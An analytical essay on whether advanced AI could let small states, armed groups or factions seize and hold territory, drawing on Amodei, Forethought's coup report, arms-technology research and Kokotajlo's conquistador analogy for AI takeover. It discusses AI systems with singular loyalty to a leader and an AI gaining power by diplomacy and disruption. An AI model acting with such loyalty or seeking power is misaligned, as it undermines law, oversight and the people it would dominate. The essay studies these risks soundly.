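# Could advanced AI let a small state or armed group seize territory or resources?

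## The claim, the actors and the terms

Taking a country by force and then ruling it has always required many people: soldiers to defeat the defenders, garrisons to stay behind, informers to report plots, and officials to collect taxes and keep records. Any of them can refuse, and sometimes they do. The concentration-of-power argument, made by several writers on artificial intelligence, is that machines could take over enough of this work for a very small number of people to seize and keep what once required a mass army.

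A small actor is a small state, a non-state group or a faction within a state, with far fewer people than the population it would dominate. It would gain coercive power from AI, which is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of force. Seizing means taking control from whoever has it, and holding means keeping that control against resistance and outside attack. Many armies have seized territory but failed to hold it.

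The strongest version of the argument starts from a ruler's dependence on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that even a dictator relies on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and a workforce for revenue, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued similarly in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that autocracies need people to carry out repression, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. If AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, a leader could rely on them instead. A leader has to earn and keep a human subordinate's allegiance, whereas developers could build allegiance into an AI system from the start. Such obedience to one person or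 small group above law and institutions is called singular loyalty. A leader with a singularly loyal workforce would not need to recruit supporters before taking power and could discard existing ones afterwards. Strikes would also be much less effective, since machines could do the strikers' work.

If the premises are true, a lack of soldiers is no longer an obstacle to domination. A small actor still wouldn't necessarily win, because the defenders can also replace their soldiers with machines, and a large rich country can buy more machines than a small one. Once headcount stops mattering, money, factories, chips and electricity matter more, and most small actors are short of those too.

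### Remote control, autonomy and the drone army

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no person aboard, though a person may control it remotely. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. John Allen, a retired general who once commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain noted the difference in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. They wrote that Islamic State fighters in Iraq had turned quadcopters into grenade bombers but flew them by remote control, without AI. In a partially autonomous system, software does some of the flying or aiming, and a person still decides what to attack. Amodei puts most of the drones now used in Ukraine in this middle group.

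Whether the argument applies depends on this distinction. If each drone needs its own pilot, an owner of 10 million drones needs 10 million pilots, more people than any country has in its active armed forces. If one person can operate a hundred drones, the owner still needs 100,000 operators, any of whom can refuse, desert or reveal the plan. The number of people giving combat orders could fall to a handful only if the drones choose and attack targets by themselves. Even then, people or robots have to build, move, charge and repair the drones.

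The figure of 10 million comes from an interview Amodei gave on 27 February 2026, hours after US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the interviewer asks what could go wrong with such weapons. Amodei first raises reliability, since the weapon might shoot a civilian or its own side. He then raises oversight, imagining "an army of 10 million drones all coordinated by one person", or by a small set of people. The drone army would lack a human army's chain of accountability, which assumes that each soldier will use common sense. In March, press reports put the warning more starkly. Business Today, for instance, reported on 7 March 2026 that a single leader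 could in theory control such an army, without soldiers able to question unlawful commands.

Amodei supposed the drone army to make a point about accountability, not to forecast one. He said that the United States might need such a fleet if its adversaries built one, but that people should first settle who holds the button and who can say no. His essay raises the same worry about too few "fingers on the button" as a danger within democracies. He was talking about the armed forces of a superpower, with a superpower's budget and industry behind them, so his remark is no evidence that an armed group or a minor state could field 10 million drones.

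In late 2026, the strongest AI systems can carry out long software tasks and advanced cyber work. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. In his January essay, he cites a finding by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours' worth of human work with 50% reliability. Newer models manage longer tasks. According to *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, a Tom's Hardware news report of September 2026, Anthropic has found that today's models can already assist with weapons engineering, military intelligence, surveillance and cyber operations. The botnet in the headline is a forecast of what Amodei fears in the next 6 to 12 months. The concentration-of-power argument assumes much more capable AI that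 beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the AI it had in mind was far beyond what then existed, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within 5 or 10 years. In his June essay, Amodei is bolder and expects what he calls "powerful AI" if the scaling trend lasts another year or two. Replacing soldiers would also require advances in robotics. Forethought repeats a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost under $1 after mass production, but concedes that matching people at every physical task will take significant further progress. Amodei told CBS News that current AI systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" to fire weapons without a human.

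### Six conditions for a seizure

Even with advanced AI, a small state or armed group would have to meet six conditions to take and keep territory or resources.

1. It must defeat the organised defenders, meaning whatever army, police or guards protect the place now, or get them to stand aside.

2. It must hold the population. The people who live there can hide, sabotage, stop work and pass information to the other side, so the new ruler has to find resisters, deter them and keep daily life running.

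3. It must keep its own force obedient. Defection, the refusal of soldiers, police or officials to carry out orders, or their change of side, has ended many bids for power. Machines might remove this danger, though the people who program and maintain them would then have some of the leverage that soldiers have now.

4. It must gain more than the seizure costs, counting the garrison, the lost trade and the damage. A movement with a cause may accept a loss for a while, but it needs someone to pay for it.

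5. It must have capabilities that its victims and their protectors lack. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend against AI-designed weapons and cyberattacks. If he is right, a victim with no such AI is in serious trouble, and a victim whose ally will lend it some is much safer.

6. It must survive the outside response, which could be sanctions, a blockade, an invasion or, at the extreme, a nuclear threat. Amodei is not sure that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with a very large lead in AI. A small actor without that lead can't count on the same doubt.

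These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that support for one step in a pathway to extinction does not automatically support the whole pathway, and the same is true here. Footage of a cheap drone destroying a tank is relevant to whether a small force can beat an army, but it provides almost no evidence about whether that force could run a hostile city for ten years.

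If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all six is about 26%. The 80% is invented, and a sceptic shouldn't rely too heavily on the result, because the conditions are linked. An actor with an enormous lead in AI would probably beat the defenders and also discourage outsiders from intervening, so meeting one condition makes meeting the others more likely. Other links work against the small actor. If a weapon is cheap enough for an armed group to buy, the group's victims can probably afford it too, and the advantage then shrinks through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holder to others by purchase, copying, publication or theft.

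An occupier would not need to control a population at a resource site where nobody lives, such as a mineral deposit in an empty desert or a stretch of seabed. Resources in space are the extreme case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)*, a paper on what would follow if AI sped up research enormously, lists races to grab offworld resources among the expected challenges. Machines could most plausibly replace people at uninhabited sites, since the occupier needs no informers and no patrols among angry civilians. The occupier would still have to drive off the guards, get the material out, find a buyer and keep rivals away, and rivals may be more willing to attack where no bystanders would be killed.

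### Three kinds of actor

A small state starts with a government, a tax base and the legal right to buy weapons and chips. It also has a fixed location, so others know where to retaliate. Allen and Husain made the case for small states early. They argued that, nuclear weapons aside, the relative size of armies had largely decided the balance of power, but that autonomous systems would make the number of able-bodied people a poor guide to military potential. Rich countries could instead attract talent, acquire intellectual property developed elsewhere and invest in machines. They cited Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and noted that the Emirates had projected force into Libya with contracted troops and a few advanced weapons. This is a reasonable argument about influence, but neither example is a conquest, and the Emirates still relied on human troops in Libya. Both men also had an interest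 in the subject, since Husain ran the AI company SparkCognition and Allen sat on its board.

A non-state group may be an armed movement or a company. An armed movement is hard to find and punish, but it has to buy weapons on the black market, use commercial drones or get help from a friendly government. Allen and Husain expected insurgents with autonomous systems to destabilise weak countries, which is less than ruling them. In their example, unknown attackers sent thirteen drones against Russia's Hmeymim airbase in Syria, and the Russians defeated them with anti-aircraft guns and electronic warfare. An AI company may have the datacentres, the best models and the people who know how to use them. Amodei thinks companies mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to build would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

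A faction that seizes control from inside a state is carrying out a coup. It may already have military rank, access to weapons and a claim to be giving lawful orders, and the population it takes over is used to obeying the state. It also does not have to beat the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could prevent the rest of the army from intervening.

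Most of the AI literature is about leading states and factions of this kind. Forethought considers the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. Amodei ranks his worries by severity, with the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large datacentres, then AI companies. His list does not include armed groups. A small state could fall into the third category by seizing the datacentres on its soil, but he considers this a lesser danger because running frontier AI does not give a country the ability to advance it.

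The conclusions of this literature do not automatically apply to small outsiders. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three of them depend on AI weapons that the state's own forces have already deployed. An outsider does not command those weapons and would have to hack them. The fourth is to build a private robot force quickly and secretly, which requires exclusive access to AI that is very good at military research. Few small states or armed groups are likely to have such access.

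Amodei gives a reason to discount small actors. He fears that large actors will seize power and that small ones will cause destruction. He thinks seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else, whereas destruction only needs an attack that is much easier to carry out than to stop. This seems right for a bid to rule the world, which would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The argument is less convincing for smaller prizes, because a state that wants its neighbour's oilfield only has to overcome the neighbour and whoever helps defend it, and sometimes the neighbour gets no outside help.

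Some commentators have applied the claim to small outsiders anyway. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, extended Amodei's warning in March to criminal organisations, imagining one person with a laptop controlling hundreds of drones. It cited the Mexican cartel CJNG, which already uses drones and AI tools, as a precedent. CJNG is a precedent for criminals having drones, but the danger DroneXL describes is mass killing, and a cartel could become much better at that without being able to govern a town with fewer men.

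## How weapons and army size have shifted power between rulers and subjects

Rulers who need their subjects as soldiers usually have to offer them something in return, and an old theory in political science is that political rights began partly in this way. A king who wants a tenth of his population in uniform has to worry that they will refuse to enlist, fight badly or turn their weapons on him, so he has much more reason to bargain than a king who can win with a few thousand professionals. If the theory is right, automating armies would remove one of the reasons that ordinary people have political power.

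*A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) recounts that Aristotle linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and galleys to radical democracy, based on who could afford to fight. Only rich families could keep warhorses, but a farmer of middling means could buy a spear and armour, and a man with no property could still pull an oar. New weapons have also shifted power towards rulers. The sociologist Michael Mann observed that early artillery made medieval castles obsolete, which strengthened kings against their nobles.

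Another sociologist, Stanislav Andreski, expressed the idea through the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. He thought a high ratio tends to reduce social inequality. In his account, cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, and conscription pushed governments to widen political rights. This pressure weakened once tanks and aircraft made mass armies obsolete.

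In his 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb", George Orwell argued that ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". Hariri and Wingender use the passage to sum up their own findings in *The Perils of Modern Arms*. Orwell's argument is about how many people can afford to fight a ruler, while Andreski's is about how many the ruler needs on his side. Rifles raised both numbers, because they were cheap and each one needed a person to fire it. A drone that flies itself may raise one without the other.

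### Why armies grew and then shrank

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested whether technology explains the size of armies, using new data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways enlarged armies in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made mass armies less desirable in the late twentieth. In an earlier working paper (2012, revised 2013), they explain that they counted the troops each government could use against foreign enemies, leaving out reserves, colonial troops and police. They also divided this count by population, which gives something close to Andreski's ratio.

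Before railways, the main limit on an army was food. Soldiers could walk to war, but their supplies had to come by wagon or from the land they crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could feed millions of men and the telegraph let generals command them, so a country could field up to 10% of its population. In the data, the average wartime army almost doubled from the seventeenth century to the eighteenth, almost tripled from the eighteenth to the nineteenth, and then grew by a factor of 5.7 in the twentieth. The share of the population under arms hardly changed from the seventeenth century through the nineteenth and jumped only in the twentieth.

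To test the explanation, Onorato and colleagues picked three dates when army size might have shifted and compared each country with itself before and after. The first was 1789, the start of the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the "nation in arms" and therefore the mass army. The second was 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, in its Italian campaign. The third was 1970, a threshold year in the development of cruise missiles. Both army size and the share of people serving rose sharply after 1859 and fell after 1970. The researchers found no significant rise after 1789.

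Army sizes did not jump in 1789, which is evidence against the view that giving people rights is enough to produce a mass army. France had just abolished the privileges of its nobles, and in 1793 its government declared that anyone could be obliged to serve. But this was an emergency measure, and Napoleon later replaced it with a more traditional conscription in which the wealthy could buy a replacement. Nationalism may still have mattered later. Using literacy as a rough proxy for it, Onorato and colleagues found that nationalism alone had no effect on army size but had a positive effect in combination with railways, possibly because people were willing to fight for the nation well before states could feed such large armies.

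Onorato and colleagues also replaced the 1859 and 1970 dates with direct measures, namely kilometres of railway and whether a country had cruise missiles. More railway went with more mobilisation and missiles went with less, and once these measures were included the dates no longer helped explain mobilisation. States that wanted big armies may have built more track, which could also produce the railway result. However, other research suggests that governments expecting war took over railways and influenced their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. Onorato and colleagues concede that they have no similar reassurance for cruise missiles, so the evidence that precision weapons shrank armies is weaker than the evidence that railways enlarged them. The missile result is still consistent with Soviet planners' fear, from the late 1970s, that American precision weapons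 would ruin their main war plan, which was to push a mass army quickly westwards across Europe.

All of this explains the size of armies, but not whether big armies produced rights. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel 2026), a conference paper on automation and democracy, cites the study for the claim that leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they also extended political rights. In the working paper, that claim is a rival explanation of army size that the researchers set out to test. The timing of reforms supports the claim better, since European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. That timing fits a bargain with soldiers, but it also fits governments that had just lost a war or feared a revolution.

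### How well armed a government is

In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and economist Asger Mose Wingender asked whether better-armed autocracies are less likely to become democracies. They studied all independent countries from 1820 to 2010, and first had to find out from archives and arms-trade records when each country adopted each of 29 weapons.

In the 2025 version of the data, the 29 weapons fall into seven groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. Each group runs from least to most advanced. Small arms, for example, start with the flintlock musket and end with the assault rifle. A country's score in a given year is the number of weapons that it either uses or has surpassed with something better in the same group. A government with only assault rifles scores 7, because the assault rifle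 is the seventh step in its group. Adding automatic machine guns would raise the score to 9.

This measure is too crude for some purposes. A fifth-generation fighter jet adds one point, the same as replacing flintlock muskets with percussion-lock ones, and a country with one tank scores the same as a country with ten thousand. Hariri and Wingender defend leaving out quantities by arguing that sources rarely give them before the twentieth century, and that armies usually standardise on a new weapon soon after adopting it. Russia, for instance, adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and had made two million within five years. The score also leaves out radar, military organisation and anything else that isn't itself a weapon, so it would miss most of what AI adds to surveillance or planning. A later version of the data, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 technologies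 and adds ballistic missiles.

The main pattern in the data is what Hariri and Wingender call a coercive imbalance, in which a ruler's weapons are far more advanced than the rest of the country's economy and society. In Western Europe, weapons and industry developed together, often in the same factories. Krupp and Vickers were steelmakers before they were arms makers, and Henry Bessemer invented modern steelmaking to build durable artillery. Industrial growth gave governments better guns, but it also created a population that could demand a say in government. Elsewhere, governments bought the guns long before their countries industrialized. According to *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* (2024), a Scientia article based on Hariri and Wingender's research, the poorest countries in 2010 had a lower income per person than the richest had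 in 1820, but on average they had adopted as many military technologies as the rich countries had in the 1960s.

### What better weapons do to uprisings

According to *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, a University of Copenhagen press release on the study, uprisings contributed to about two in three successful transitions to democracy between 1820 and 2010. The release's main estimate is that an autocracy with the most advanced arms is about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic in any given year than one with the least advanced arms. Scientia puts the gap over ten years at 14 points, slightly more than ten times 1.3, presumably because of rounding. In a simpler comparison that adjusts for income per person, autocracies with better weapons than the median were half as likely to democratise as those with worse ones.

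Hariri and Wingender (2025) use a database of resistance movements to study what happens after people start to resist. They split autocracies into better-armed and worse-armed halves, allowing for income. In the worse-armed half, the start of a resistance movement raises the chance of democratisation by 15 percentage points one year later, and the chance stays higher for several years. In the better-armed half, the effect is small and statistically insignificant after one year and about zero after that. Most of the overall difference comes from before the Second World War and after 1989, so the pattern may have been different during the Cold War. The index also doesn't measure whether the soldiers holding these weapons were willing to fire them.

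The pair's second study, summarised in their Journal of Politics blog post *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, follows countries from 1850 to 2010 and looks at institutions more broadly. It concludes that coercive imbalances lead to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies. Governments with large imbalances also invest less in statistics such as censuses. The explanation is close to Andreski's. A ruler who needs a mass army has to register people, tax them and keep them reasonably content, which produces a working bureaucracy and often a parliament. Modern weapons reduce the need for a mass army because they destroy more per dollar and per soldier. Consistent with that, Hariri and Wingender find that at a given level of military spending, countries with better weapons have fewer soldiers.

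Advanced arms reduce every form of regime change except military coups, on which they have no measurable effect. Hariri and Wingender suggest that better weapons make officers more able to seize power but also less inclined to, since new equipment keeps them happy.

### Separating cause from correlation

A dictator who is already secure may buy more tanks, in which case the tanks are not what keeps him in power. Hariri and Wingender therefore used geography to predict which countries would get weapons for reasons unrelated to how secure their rulers were. Weapons spread outwards from the countries that invent them, and a country tends to get one sooner if nearby countries have it. They predicted each country's arsenal from the weapons other countries had adopted, giving nearer countries more weight, and checked whether a larger predicted arsenal goes with fewer transitions to democracy. Economists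 call this kind of predictor an instrumental variable.

The method gives a causal answer only if other countries' weapons affect a country's politics solely through its own weapons. This is a demanding assumption, because a neighbour that buys tanks is also a threat, and the threat of war could change domestic politics whether or not the government buys tanks in response. Hariri and Wingender's own later data give some reason to doubt it. When a neighbour takes up a weapon within ten years of its invention, a country adopts it about three years sooner, which they see as a reaction to danger. The Soviet Union might also have given nearby countries both weapons and political support for their ruling parties.

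Hariri and Wingender checked for some of these problems and found that their predictor was unrelated to income, trade, wars between states and smaller military disputes. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, independently reproduced the main results and found that leaving out any one country, decade or region made little difference. Giving older weapons less weight produced estimates of similar size, though some were less statistically significant.

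The predictor did less well in its checks, as it seems to be related to four variables it should be unrelated to. Sen and colleagues shuffled it at random 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce links as strong as the real ones. This was rare for all four variables, with the highest p-value being 0.021, for wars between states. They caution that they shuffled the finished predictor because rebuilding it each time would have taken about ten days of computing. The link between advanced weapons and fewer transitions looks solid. The weapons plausibly cause the difference, but this is less certain than the headline estimate suggests.

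### Dictators with mass armies, democracies without them

Mass armies have served dictatorships too. The Soviet Union had one for decades without competitive elections. Onorato and colleagues mention China in the 1940s, where the People's Liberation Army recruited from peasants after land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges. The peasants gained land and equal standing in return for fighting, but not the vote. Onorato and colleagues therefore propose a weaker form of the theory, in which mass service goes with equal rights for everyone, however restricted those rights may be. This version fits the Chinese case but gives little reason to expect democracy.

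The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that countries with more military personnel per inhabitant are less likely to become democratic, a result that Hariri and Wingender cite as complementary to their own. One might expect the opposite if a high participation ratio gave people bargaining power. A ruler with a large army has more people to bargain with, but he also has more people to send against protesters. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether he needs the army mainly for foreign wars or for use at home.

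Rulers have also made concessions for reasons that have little to do with recruitment. Von Knebel lists economic growth, falling inequality and employers' need for educated workers. Fear of revolution is another reason. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, reportedly said that its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* tries to measure this effect by looking at riots caused by drought, which governments don't control. It reports that these riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. So people whom the army doesn't need can still win concessions by posing a threat, unless the government has good enough weapons to ignore them.

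Many democracies have also survived the end of conscription. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and Britain ended national service a decade earlier, and neither took the vote away afterwards. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and remains a democracy. Von Knebel distinguishes why democracies arise from why they last, and includes economic performance and better decision-making among the reasons they last. Rights first granted in exchange for military service may persist because courts, parties and voters now defend them. Democracy has been retreating more recently, with 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023 by one count that von Knebel cites, but there is little reason to attribute that to the end of the draft.

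These cases are good evidence that democracy doesn't collapse as soon as rulers stop needing mass armies. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Costa Rica's government still needed workers, taxpayers and police officers. The concentration-of-power argument depends on a ruler being able to do without most of them at once, which no country has tried.

### Are AI weapons cheap or costly?

By Orwell's test of whether the dominant weapon is cheap or expensive, AI could favour either ordinary people or the powerful. An armed group can afford to buy and adapt small drones, but few organisations can afford the computing needed to train a frontier AI model. If cheap drones become the dominant weapon, ordinary people will have a chance against their rulers. If winning depends on having the best AI for planning, hacking and coordinating machines, a few rich states and companies will have the advantage.

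Some precision weapons have already become cheaper. Burilkov, in *The democratisation of asymmetry*, notes that until recently only powerful militaries had precision-guided missiles, and that Iran-backed groups such as the Houthis now have them. Houthi attacks led Qatar to suspend gas deliveries to Europe, even though several Western warships were in the Red Sea. Onorato and colleagues say that weapons of this sort let great powers manage with smaller armies. Von Knebel thinks autonomous weapons could spread in the same way. Automation would end the exchange of votes for military service, but one forecast is that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to non-state groups within two decades. If that happens, rulers might still have to appease people who could use them. The drawback is that some of those people would be very dangerous.

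But a low price alone has never been enough for a weapon to shift power from rulers to subjects. Scientia reports that an assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times what a flintlock did in the first half of the nineteenth century, and it is far more lethal. Rifles stayed cheap, but they stopped being the dominant weapon once governments had tanks and aircraft. Von Knebel notes that across countries there is little correlation between a heavily armed population and democracy. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Whether small drones are similarly outmatched depends on how well expensive defences work against them.

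Orwell also assumed that someone has to hold the weapon. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 soldiers and one in twenty of his million subjects owns a rifle. The rebels outnumber his army five to one, and he can't easily catch up, because every extra rifle needs another loyal soldier. If a drone costs as much as a rifle and needs no operator, he can buy 100,000 of them, and his subjects' numbers help them only if they have the money to match. The drone is cheap enough to favor the subjects by Orwell's test, but it removes the link Andreski drew between military strength and the number of people willing to fight. The advantage then goes to the richer side, which in most countries is the government.

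If a small actor relied on cheap drones, the people it ruled could buy them too. Expensive weapons would protect it much better, but it would have to get them first. Poor governments have obtained such weapons for more than a century by importing what they could not make. Hariri and Wingender note, however, that some small countries have gone without tanks, artillery and aircraft because of the cost, and have relied on allies or remoteness instead. An armed group would find importing harder than a government does. Every buyer in Hariri and Wingender's data is a recognised state, which already had a government and a budget before it bought tanks.

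## Small forces that conquered large populations

In the early sixteenth century, expeditions that each began with a few hundred Spaniards conquered the two largest empires in the Americas. In the same period, Portuguese expeditions of about a thousand soldiers seized ports around the Indian Ocean. These conquests seem to contradict the premise that taking a country requires many people. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then working with the research group AI Impacts, used them to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a large part of the world. He was writing about an AI system acting for itself, but the argument would apply equally well to a few people who control one.

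The invaders really were few. Most of them still had a large army, which they recruited from the people who already lived there.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million inhabitants, more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and governed through him until the inhabitants rebelled and drove the Spaniards out.

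Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in 1521 with a much larger army. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, counts 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native Americans on the Spanish side, or about 83 local people for every European. Kokotajlo puts the number of allies at between 80,000 and 200,000. The allies fought on land and in canoes, carried supplies, and hauled thirteen small warships to the lake in pieces. Even so, the city held out for three months.

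Francisco Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor is the best example of a tiny force succeeding alone. Pizarro entered the empire in 1532 with 167 men and no local allies, surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and seized the emperor, Atahualpa. He extorted a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, which Hoffman calculates was more than Pizarro and his men could have earned in 250 years as labourers in Spain. He then executed Atahualpa anyway. A force of 167 would have been enough if the men had wanted only treasure.

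Ruling the empire took many more people. Pizarro allied with some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, and the Spaniards then governed through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and rebelled, and in 1536 an army of more than 100,000 besieged 190 Spaniards in Cuzco for a year. The Spaniards survived with help from local allies. They did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

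The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque faced better-armed opponents, some of whom had more cannons and gunpowder than he did. He planned to capture strategic ports so that nobody else could trade there, and had largely done so by 1513. At Malacca, a trading city on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, the defenders outnumbered the Portuguese by nearly twenty to one. They attacked with war elephants, which the Portuguese turned back with pikes. The Portuguese then built a fortress that they could supply by sea. In 1568 it survived a siege by a force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies.

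But Albuquerque was not trying to govern the interior of Asia, and his successors never did. *Portuguese Diplomacy in Asia in the Sixteenth Century* (2011) quotes an early seventeenth-century author who reckoned that the king had no more than twenty leagues of land between Macao and the Cape of Good Hope. Portugal had only about one and a half million people, so it could hardly have garrisoned much more. Even the ports depended on outsiders. Scammell (1988), in *The Pillars of Empire*, argues that the Portuguese needed considerable local help to establish themselves in Asia, and even more to survive there over the next two centuries. By 1684 there was talk of abandoning Goa, their main base in India, because it was too large to defend.

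### What Kokotajlo infers

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors show that a newcomer can conquer without being stronger than everyone else combined. If newcomers did have to be that strong, an AI that starts out with few resources would need almost magical technology to take over the world. The conquistadors had better weapons than their enemies, but the weapons had obvious limits. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk about the same cases, Kokotajlo noted that their guns took about two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

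Kokotajlo also doubts that the equipment alone would have been enough. If Cortés had given all of it to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, Kokotajlo does not think they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than Cortés did. He guesses that conquest also required strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the invaders had acquired through practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. An AI with a similar edge in planning and persuasion might then need no new physical technology. Kokotajlo cautions that he is no historian and that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI.

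In the talk, he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". An invader wins a small fight, starts to look like the eventual winner, and picks up allies for a bigger fight. This is a good description of what Cortés did. His force was no longer small by the time it beat the empire, so the conquest of Mexico is not really an exception to the rule that conquest needs manpower.

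Kokotajlo argues that luck is unlikely to explain his three cases, because people from one corner of Europe made all three conquests within a few decades and there were few failed attempts to set against them. One failure, which Hoffman mentions, was the Spanish and Portuguese attempt to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola. Another was the expedition that Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's former captains, led to the northern Inca lands in 1534. He lost many people in the snow of the Andes and found that a rival Spaniard had got there first.

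Small forces also did best where somebody else had already organised the population. The Spaniards could capture the Aztec and Inca emperors and take over their systems of tribute. Less hierarchical peoples, such as the nomads of the North American plains, adopted parts of European technology and fought on as guerrillas into the nineteenth century.

### How much was disease?

Many readers of Kokotajlo's argument replied that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Europeans brought smallpox and measles to the Americas, where nobody had immunity. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, months before the siege, and killed the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic killed the Inca ruler and helped set off the civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived, though Hoffman cites doubts that the epidemic could have been smallpox.

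The timing in Mexico suggests that disease was not the whole explanation. By the time the epidemic came, Cortés had held one emperor captive, lost the city and found allies for a second attempt. Smallpox killed those allies too, although Cortés replaced their dead leaders with men loyal to him. Disease also does not explain the Portuguese victories in Asia, where people had the same immunity as Europeans. In Africa, tropical diseases kept most European invaders out until the nineteenth century.

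The disagreement is partly about how much an epidemic weakens a state. If disease killed nine-tenths of an empire of five million, the 500,000 survivors would still outnumber an expedition of 500 by a thousand to one. But a government that lost most of its commanders and officials might stop functioning, and its power would then fall by far more than nine-tenths. Kokotajlo partly accepts this. He suspects that disease helped the conquistadors mainly by causing chaos they could exploit, and concludes that a moderate advantage combined with general disruption can let a tiny group dominate a much larger region. This claim is weaker than his original one, but it would still be worrying because civil wars and collapsing governments are common.

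### Technology or allies?

Hoffman gives most of the credit to technology. By 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun, Europeans already controlled 35% of the world's land. In *The Power of Gunpowder* (Caltech Magazine, 2016), he said that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". He defines gunpowder technology very broadly, to include swords, pikes, training and supply as well as guns, armed ships and fortresses. In Peru, the most useful part was an old one, horsemen with swords and lances, who could scatter the Inca infantry and cut them down. The historian Daniel Headrick makes a similar case for the nineteenth century, citing steamboats, quinine against malaria and fast-firing rifles.

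In Hoffman's account, Europe led in these technologies because its rulers fought each other constantly and spent heavily doing so. In the 1780s France spent over 7% of its GDP on war and Britain 12%, well over twice China's level. The overseas expeditions were small, but they carried weapons and skills that large states had spent centuries developing.

Many historians of Spanish America now think it is a mistake to ask how so few Spaniards beat so many people. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight books, calls the question misleading. In one of those books, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall points out that a significant number of the conquistadors were Black Africans and that many more were Indigenous. In another, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples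 of the region. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, joined the Spaniards because they found them useful. Restall now regrets using the phrase "native allies", because local leaders were often the ones who forged the alliances.

The political scientist Paul MacDonald makes a similar argument about European conquests in Asia and Africa in his book *Networks of Domination*. According to the synopsis on the bookseller Powell's website, European states did best where they could recruit local collaborators and exploit divisions among elites.

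J. C. Sharman, another political scientist, goes further and doubts that Europeans had much of a military advantage before the Industrial Revolution. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that the innovations that transformed war within Europe were absent from its overseas expeditions, which were tiny and rarely fought with massed musketeers. He thinks Europeans' early expansion happened because they had local support and, above all, because they deferred to the strong states they met in Asia, often getting their trading posts by asking for permission.

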